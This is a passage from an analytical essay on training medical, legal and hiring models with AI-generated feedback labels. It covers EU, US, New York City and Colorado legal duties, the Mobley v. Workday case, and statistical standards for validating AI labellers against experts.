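A company can publish its constitution, and a patients' group or a bar association can dispute a line of it. Crowd labels were no more accountable than such written criteria, because the workers were anonymous and nobody wrote down their personal standards. But outside review is much less practical for rubrics written prompt by prompt than for a constitution of 16 principles. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics contain well over 100,000 criteria, far more than any patients' group could review. Publication also doesn't oblige a developer to answer its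 critics.

Another objection is that nobody can be asked for the reasons behind a label. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that language models increasingly act like judges, interpreting general rules and past examples to decide new cases. But a court judge gives reasons that later courts can use, while a preference label records only which response won. A developer can ask an AI labeller to explain its choice, but the AI judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the details that had influenced them. Crowd workers usually gave no reasons for their labels either.

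The harm also occurs several steps away from whoever chose the labeller. One company may build the labeller, a second may use it to train a model, a third may turn that model into a screening product, and an employer may buy the product. Each can blame another and may be partly right.

Finally, a person can't contest a training label. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to reconsider her application, but the label that trained the model to reject her was probably for someone else's résumé. Deleting that label would change nothing if thousands of similar labels remained. Similarly, a patient can consent to using a health assistant, but she has no practical way to consent to the judgements that shaped it.

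Patients can't contest their doctor's medical school marks, but they rely on the doctor being licensed, able to explain decisions and open to being sued. By the same reasoning, people could tolerate AI labels they can't contest if someone had to answer for the finished system and could find and correct its faults. The comparison is limited, because a badly trained doctor harms the patients of one practice, while one labeller can affect many models and leave the same applicant rejected by many employers. Even with that limit, much of the ethical dispute becomes a question of who is responsible for what.

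### What "advisory" could mean in training

*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in health care, argues that the judges' outputs "must remain advisory rather than authoritative". It calls for human oversight, outside audits, monitoring after release, and a way to appeal or override a verdict. It also recommends having several human raters set the standard, so that one person's view doesn't become the "ground truth".

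This is easy to apply when a judge evaluates a finished clinical system, because a person can read the evaluation before deciding whether to use the system. But during training, the label changes the model whether or not anyone reads it. Genovese and colleagues point to the danger when they describe an early GPT-4 judge that scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones, even when human raters preferred the human-written ones. If such a judge supplied the rewards, its bias toward AI text could reinforce itself.

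If a person approved every label, the AI labeller would be literally advisory, but this would defeat the purpose of AI feedback. Checking the 182,831 AI labels used for Constitutional AI would take more than 3,000 hours at one minute each. Reviewing only the finished model is far less work, but by then the reviewer can only accept or reject it.

A more practical arrangement would be to treat AI labels as provisional until experts have checked a random sample for each group. The experts would need the power to discard a batch of labels, change a criterion and have the model retrained. A patient's complaint could then lead to a change in a criterion, even if nobody could trace the advice she received to a particular label.

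### Where the legal duties fall

Laws differ in whether they reach the feedback itself and in whom they hold responsible.

| Rules | Do they reach AI feedback? | Who has the main duty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, at least when it forms a training data set | The system's provider |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, but they require only disclosure | The model's developer |
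| US federal discrimination law in hiring | Only as possible evidence | The employer, and possibly its software supplier |
| New York City's hiring law | No | The employer or employment agency |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Indirectly, through documentation of training data | Both the developer and the user |
| US medical device rules | Indirectly, through the regulator's review | The manufacturer |

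### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act places most duties on a system's *provider*, which develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A hospital, law firm or employer that uses the system is a *deployer* and has fewer duties. The strictest rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and that classification differs greatly between medicine, law and hiring.

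The rules cover hiring most fully. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies tools as high-risk if they rank candidates or score their answers, even if recruiters can override the result, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Calling a score advisory therefore doesn't exempt the tool. Tools that help applicants tailor their own CVs are outside the category, so if a screening tool favours AI-written CVs, the high-risk rules apply to the employer's tool but not to the applicant's.

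In law, the category covers tools that help courts or other dispute-resolution bodies interpret facts and apply the law. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page places software that drafts judgments in the category but leaves out court chatbots that explain procedures and deadlines. An assistant that advises a tenant or drafts for a law firm also appears to fall outside the category, because it doesn't assist a court.

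In medicine, who is responsible and what the law requires often depend on whether the software is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that emergency triage systems may qualify as such devices. A general assistant that happens to answer health questions is harder to classify.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including hiring and courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release a résumé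 screener in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private employers without meeting the rules.

### The duty to examine training data

The most important provision for AI feedback is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the amended text of the EU AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The duty extends to "annotation" and "labelling", and the article emphasises cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

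Article 10 doesn't mention AI feedback, but its wording fits a stored set of preference labels well. It is less clear whether the article covers direct RLAIF, where the labeller scores each new response during training. This method may leave no fixed data set to examine, so a developer could argue that the scores fall outside the article. That reading would exempt the method in which the labeller's faults most directly affect the model being trained, which fits poorly with the rule's purpose.

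A provider also has to know what feedback went into the model it bought. If an employer turns a general assistant into a résumé screener and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the European Union's 2026 amendments require the assistant's original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use could leave the employer with a provider's duties but without that help.

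Suppliers of models, tools and services used in a high-risk system must also agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The supplier of a labeller used only during training might dispute that this requirement applies, because the labeller is not obviously part of the finished system.

Checking agreement group by group often requires sensitive data such as ethnicity or health records. The 2026 regulation makes this easier by letting developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, including outside the high-risk categories. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data won't work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and can't pass it to other parties, which could make it hard for a hospital to have an outside company test a labeller on real records. This permission already applies, but the duty to examine high-risk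 systems' data does not.

Deployers also have some duties. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. A public hospital using AI to recruit nurses would need to do this, but a private company doing the same generally would not. The assessment covers how the system will be used and doesn't require the hospital to inspect training labels.

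### Disclosure by developers of general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used in training, whatever their customers use the models for. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" in that content. A developer must state whether it trained on another model's outputs, and must name that model if it is on the market or describe it if it is not.

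The template doesn't require companies to disclose the constitution or rubric, how well the labeller agrees with experts, or the results of any bias test. The European Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets about how companies train their models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the summaries as a means of exercising rights, especially over copyright and data protection. Bias is a lesser concern, although the Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model to prevent discrimination.

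Even the name of the labelling model is useful, because if the model is public, a hospital can test it. The disclosure rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### US discrimination law and the Workday case

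US federal law forbids discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under *disparate impact*, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intent to discriminate, unless it can justify the practice. Rejected applicants therefore need to show what the finished system did, but they don't need to prove that a labeller was biased. The training labels matter mainly as evidence of why the system did it.

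*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a software supplier, as well as the employers that use its product, can be liable. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

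In 2024 the court let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs had plausibly claimed that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions. In May 2025 the court allowed them to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim. Workday had objected that its tools work differently for each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court rejected this objection because the plaintiffs alleged one common policy of using Workday's system to score and screen applicants. They also alleged "biased training data", but the court did not decide whether the data was biased. The case could be very large, since Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday told the court its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected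 applications in the period concerned.

Workday argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, a view that two federal appeals courts had taken, according to HR Dive. The judge disagreed and, on 6 July 2026, refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. In June she had also let claims under California law proceed. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminated.

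Law360 reports that on 1 June 2026 the judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company need not hand it over. This procedural ruling may be the most important one for AI feedback, because anyone suing over a biased labeller could face the same barrier. The privilege may encourage companies to test, since they can do so without creating evidence against themselves. But it also means that older applicants can't find out what a company knows about how its system treats them.

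A company that supplied only the labeller would be harder to hold liable than Workday, because the agency argument depends on employers delegating part of their hiring to a supplier. Employers don't delegate any hiring to a labeller they may never have heard of.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on AI in hiring had also been deleted. The order doesn't abolish private claims, so lawsuits such as Mobley's now matter more.

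### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares outcomes across groups with an *impact ratio*:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

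If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, although Bone and colleagues found that models tended to favour younger applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to examine the training labels. It covers only tools that replace or heavily influence human judgement, so an employer that gives a score little weight may not need an audit.

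Colorado's 2024 AI Act is broader, covering decisions about employment, health care and legal services, among others. As passed, it required developers to document for their customers what kind of data they had trained on and how they had checked it for bias. Employers, hospitals and other users had to assess the system's impact, tell people about adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The appeal would let people contest the outcome, but not the labels used to train the system.

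Colorado's legislature postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for further changes. A company therefore needs to check its current duties in the version now in force rather than rely on the 2024 text.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices explain how they labelled their data and report performance for different groups of patients. This could bring AI feedback into the FDA's review, but draft guidance isn't binding, and the FDA may never review a general-purpose assistant that its developer doesn't offer for medical use.

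Federal law also exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently rather than rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

The condition protects patients well against a wrong dose, which a doctor can check. It protects them much less against the kind of bias in the lawyer and office cleaner example, which a doctor can't see by reviewing one patient's case.

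## What evidence would justify relying on AI feedback?

None of these laws sets a level of accuracy or fairness that an AI labeller must reach before a developer trains a medical, legal or hiring model on its labels. A convincing case would have four stages. First, the developer defines what the labels should measure. Second, the developer shows that the labeller judges about as well as experts for every group. Third, the developer runs a trial comparing a model trained on AI labels with one trained on expert labels. Fourth, the developer releases the model on a limited scale and tracks what happens to people. In medicine, no published study appears to have completed the third stage.

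### Defining the label and the harm

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scribe, a program that writes up consultations. Its note leaves out that the patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge whose rubric has no item on follow-up instructions can pass the note, and training on such verdicts could make the omission more common. Collecting more expert labels under the same incomplete rubric would not reveal the fault. Before collecting any labels, the developer should therefore write down what a good answer does for the person affected, which errors count as serious and who could suffer from them, including people who never use the model, such as job applicants.

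The definition also has to allow for questions without an answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) re-examined MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions that require a model to calculate medical scores from patient notes. MedCalc-Bench's developers had used GPT-4 for part of the labelling. The paper found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or belonged to questions that nobody could answer from the notes. One question called for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. A labeller that must always give a number or pick a winner will label such a case anyway.

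In hiring, "suitable" could mean that recruiters would interview the applicant or that the applicant would do the job well. Labels that match recruiters' choices are accurate under the first definition but may be wrong under the second, because recruiters strongly favoured people from famous employers.

Expert disagreement also means different things for different criteria. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note keeps the emergency instruction, one of them has made a mistake, but they can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues would test a labeller against the settled answer on the first kind of criterion and, on the second, check whether its label falls within the range of clinicians' views.

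This stage fails if qualified people can't apply the definition consistently, as happened when the psychiatrists had incompatible rules on "boundaries". It also fails if the developer can't tell which cases belong to a group that the model could harm.

### Comparing the labeller with experts

The AI labeller should agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others as well as that person did. Every annotator has to label every case, which is hard to arrange with busy specialists.

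Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their program draws a random sample of cases, picks three human labels for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used earlier for lawyers. It then replaces one human label per case with the AI's, recalculates alpha, and repeats the procedure hundreds of times. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, agreement falls by less than

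$$\varepsilon=0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

where $R_h$ is the agreement among people alone. If experts reach 0.60, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56. About 100 cases were often enough.

Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with datasets, or in 95 when they used their best prompts. The outcome depended more on the dataset than on the model, so passing on discharge summaries wouldn't justify using the same model to label advice about drugs.

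One dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations recorded the raters' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the test when the labels came from all raters. When Omar and colleagues ran it within each of 13 groups of raters, three of the four failed among Latinx raters. A hospital would also need to divide the cases by patient group, since a labeller can match every group of doctors and still do worse on one patient group's cases.

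The test can't detect errors that the AI shares with people, because people's labels are its only standard. The permitted loss also grows as people disagree more. A model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and the recommended minimum agreement for using the test is 0.2.

An AI judge can agree with clinicians on most cases and still miss every dangerous one. In a constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge passes five unsafe notes out of 100 and rejects five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians 90% of the time. It catches 45 of the unsafe notes if there are 50, but none if there are only five. They also cite an evaluation of software for children's doctors in which AI judges passed 89 to 100% of the answers physicians rated unsafe.

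The developer therefore needs a separate test on known serious errors. If a labeller catches all 59 errors in a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such errors. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a sample of 299 errors, and the labeller must catch them all. A labeller that misses more than the agreed share of serious errors fails, however well it does on average.

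### How many cases this takes

Suppose the labeller agrees with experts at rate $p_1$ in one group and $p_2$ in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs this many cases in each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

| Aim | Cases needed |
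|---|---|
| Detect 85% against 80% agreement | about 900 in each group |
| Detect 85% against 83% agreement | about 5,300 in each group |
| Rule out that one group is more than 5 points worse, if both are really at 85% | about 800 in each group |
| Rule out that one group is more than 2 points worse, if both are really at 85% | about 5,000 in each group |
| Rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000, with no serious error |

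The last row follows from $0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$. If one label in 1,000 were seriously wrong, a random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no such errors. A developer who wants this assurance for each group needs 3,000 cases from each.

Even a labeller with half the permitted error rate would have a 78% chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 cases, so planning a larger sample from the start is sensible. If one serious error occurs, about 4,700 cases are needed to support the same conclusion.

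At the price the Rwandan study paid per clinician evaluation, having three clinicians judge 900 cases in each of two groups would cost about $50,000, and 5,300 cases in each group would cost about $290,000. These sums are small for a large AI company but not for a hospital that wants to check a labeller itself.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer tests 100 cases in each group and finds 85% agreement in one and 75% in the other. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −1 to 21 points. The data are compatible with both equal treatment and a very large disadvantage for the second group. Testing fewer cases would make a finding of "no significant difference" even more likely.

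The same caution applies to comparisons on general-purpose tasks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that Lee and colleagues found "no statistically significant preference" between models trained on AI and human feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good.

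To show equivalence, the developer chooses the largest acceptable gap (the margin) in advance and checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If only a loss matters, the developer tests for *non-inferiority*, which requires the interval to exclude any loss larger than the margin. With 900 cases in each group and agreement of 85% and 83%, the interval runs from about −1.4 to 5.4 points. The labeller would narrowly fail with a 5-point margin, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

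The margin should be based on how much harm it would allow. In the example of the lawyer and the office cleaner, one patient in 50 had a condition that only an early scan would catch. If the scan rate is 5 percentage points lower, 50 fewer patients in every 1,000 are scanned and one more is diagnosed late. If clinicians and patients' representatives would accept at most one more late diagnosis per 1,000 patients, the margin for the trained model's scan rate is 5 percentage points.

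The labels need a much tighter margin than the trained model, because training can widen a gap. In the idealised calculation with β at 0.1, a 5-point gap in the labels (52.5% against 47.5%) becomes a gap of about 46 points in the model. To keep the final gap to 5 points, the gap in the labels could be only half a point. Experts would have to judge about 157,000 comparisons for each group to rule out a larger gap in the labels. The labels alone don't show how far real training will fall short of the formula, so tests on the trained model are essential.

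### How researchers validate medical judges now

Current practice falls far short of this standard. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies published up to January 2026. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Thirty-six studies did no bias testing, only one tested for demographic bias, and none checked whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time. In 36 studies the judge came from OpenAI's GPT family, so many of the judges may miss the same errors.

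The review proposes MedJUDGE, a framework with stricter requirements for higher clinical risk. The lowest level covers research and education, the middle one covers work that a person must check before it affects care, and the highest covers output that directly informs care. At every level, changing the order of the answers or the scoring scale must shift scores by less than 5%, and the correlation between score and length must stay below 0.2. At the two higher levels, developers must test a judge for demographic bias before deploying it. The highest level also requires specialists from several institutions and an outside audit of the bias tests. Under MedJUDGE, developers should keep adding experts until one more changes the measured agreement by less than 0.05.

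MedJUDGE also limits the error rate of the whole judging system to 30%, 10% and 5% at the three levels. Adding judges may not be enough to meet the strictest limit. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong in about 6% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, which the review describes as a plausible worst case for related models, the majority is wrong in 11%.

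The review presents these limits as starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks. A limit on all errors counts a misplaced comma the same as a missed heart attack, so a developer would still need a separate limit for serious errors. MedJUDGE's requirements also cover only the judge, so a labeller could meet all of them before anyone had compared a model trained on its labels with one trained on doctors' labels.

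### Training one model on each kind of label

For that comparison, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose training two copies of the same model, changing only the source of the labels. Both copies would use the same cases, number of labels, training method and computing power. Experts would then compare the two models' answers to new cases without knowing which model produced each answer.

If the two models are equally good, about 785 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing that the AI-trained one wins at least 45% of the time. The developer should also train each version several times, because two runs on identical labels can produce models that differ by chance. More comparisons between the same two models won't remove that uncertainty.

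Abou Mrad and colleagues found no such prospective comparison among the clinical models they reviewed. Several studies contain part of it:

- *ResidencyRL* (2026) has the blinded experts. Clinicians preferred a model trained with automated grading to its starting model in 87.6% of 97 cases. The study shows that this training can produce answers that clinicians prefer, but it had no version trained on expert labels. With only 97 cases, an even result between two such versions would have left an interval from 40% to 60%.
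- Ye and colleagues have the matched training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B identically, one on MedCalc-Bench's original labels and one on labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro had recalculated. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves, the second copy was right 51.9% of the time and the first 38.4%. This is good evidence that wrong labels damage a medical model, but AI had a hand in both sets. The 50 cases were also ones on which the two sets disagreed strongly.
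- Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, have physicians on one side. They trained Qwen3-4B on 7,034 medical questions, first with rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 and then with the same rubrics after physicians had revised them. The revised rubrics raised the overall HealthBench score from 46.9 to 51.0 but lowered the score on another benchmark's safety and ethics questions from 85.3 to 81.7. Both versions learned from an AI judge's scores, the drafts already reflected physicians' preferences, and no clinicians compared the finished models.

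Cost does not fully excuse the gap. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' project spent 632 hours labelling every pair of answers three times and revising the rubrics, which cost about $15,000. Their labels would have been an imperfect standard, since all three physicians agreed on only 55% of pairs. A trial should therefore have several experts judge each case, for both the training labels and the final comparison.

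Hiring and law need their own trials. An employer's supplier could test both models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate has more of the required qualifications, as Castleman and colleagues did. It could also vary the applicant's age or dialect. To test a legal assistant, lawyers could compare the advice each model gives to two tenants with the same defence.

A hospital or employer that buys a finished model usually can't train a matched copy, so it can't measure the effect of the AI labels. It can still compare the product with its current practice, which is enough to decide whether to use it.

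### Counterfactual tests on the finished models

Blinded experts who read one answer at a time can miss unequal treatment, so both models also need counterfactual tests. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides a demanding set. It reports *red-teaming*, or deliberate attempts to make a system fail, on 15 finished models. Its bias tests are 415 short clinical cases with multiple-choice questions, for example about urgency or treatment.

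Each model answered the original case five times, and the most common answer became the reference. An attacking program with access to this answer then chose the change most likely to alter it. The model answered five more times, and the researchers recorded whether its most common answer had changed.

| Change to the case | Average share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A sentence that invites a reasoning error, such as deferring to a senior colleague | 81.1% |
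| The patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| The patient's identity, such as ethnicity, income or housing | 24.0% |
| The patient's dialect, language or manner | 23.9% |

The 24% for identity is a worst-case rate, because the program picked whichever identity seemed most likely to change the answer. It doesn't show which groups got worse advice. Some changed answers may have been appropriate, since a patient without a home may need a different recovery plan. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

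A developer could still use the method in the trial, giving the attacking program the same number of attempts on the AI-trained and expert-trained models and comparing how often each model changes its answer and in which direction. With 415 cases and rates near 24%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6 points if the two sets of results were independent. A 5-point margin would therefore need more cases. Because the program adapts to each model, the developer should also test both models on a fixed set of realistic counterfactual pairs.

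The AI-trained model fails this stage if experts might prefer the expert-trained model by more than the margin, or if it treats groups more unequally than the expert-trained model does. It also fails if its advice to any group falls below an absolute minimum standard. This minimum is needed because the expert-trained model may itself undertreat poor patients, and matching it would not justify releasing either model.

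### Releasing the model narrowly

A model that passes could start in one clinic or one type of job, with people making the final decisions. The developer then has to track what happens to each group, but serious harm is often too rare to give an early warning. In the example of the lawyer and the cleaner, 6 per 1,000 lawyers and 9 per 1,000 cleaners get a late diagnosis. Detecting that difference would take about 13,000 patients in each group, while detecting the difference in scan rates behind it, 70% versus 55%, would take about 160. The developer can therefore detect a problem in the recommendations long before it shows up in outcomes, although the analysis has to adjust for how ill the patients are, since that may differ between real groups.

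Employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Interviewing a random sample of them from each group would give some evidence.

After any change to the labeller or its prompt, the developer should compare the labeller with experts again before the next round of training. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI scribes in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. MedJUDGE recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases and investigating any deviation of more than 5%. Because a fixed set can reveal changes in the labeller but not in the patients, experts also need to judge new cases, especially when a new hospital or country starts using the model.

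A small rise in the rate at which experts disagree with AI labels is easier to detect when monthly differences are added up. Suppose experts audit 200 labels a month and normally disagree with 20. If the true rate rises from 10% to 13%, a typical month has 26 disagreements, which could easily be chance. After a year, there would be about 72 more disagreements than expected, about five times the normal variation. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose charts that add up these differences over time.

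This stage fails if a group's results cross a limit that the developer set before release. The developer should then withdraw the model, even if the labeller's scores are still rising. Because people may already depend on the system, the developer should have a tested fallback ready.

### Is this stricter than the standard for human labels?

Developers have trained assistants on crowd workers' labels without a matched trial or 3,000 error-free cases from each group. Many experts might also fail such tests, because physicians often disagree with one another, as do recruiters. Delaying the use of AI feedback can also hurt people if it would have produced a better health assistant than the one they now use.

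However, much of the proposed standard compares AI labellers with experts. The amount of disagreement allowed starts from how much experts disagree with one another, and the trial applies the same tests to expert labels and AI labels. If the model trained on expert labels does worse, the evidence favours the AI labeller.

The extra checks on AI labels are justified because these labels tend to contain less noise but more bias than human ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* warns that if the labeller's principles are flawed, training will "consistently and efficiently instill those flaws". But human raters with the same training and employer can share a bias too, and developers should test them for it if their labels will shape medical advice for millions of people. The objection therefore supports raising the standard for human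 labels more than it supports lowering the standard for AI labels.

Higher-risk uses should also require more evidence. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison and a monitored release for a narrow, low-risk change, but want a prospective study in real clinical work for broad changes that are hard to reverse. Similarly, a labeller that shapes advice about chest pain needs thousands of expert labels, which would be unnecessary for one that scores only the layout of appointment letters.
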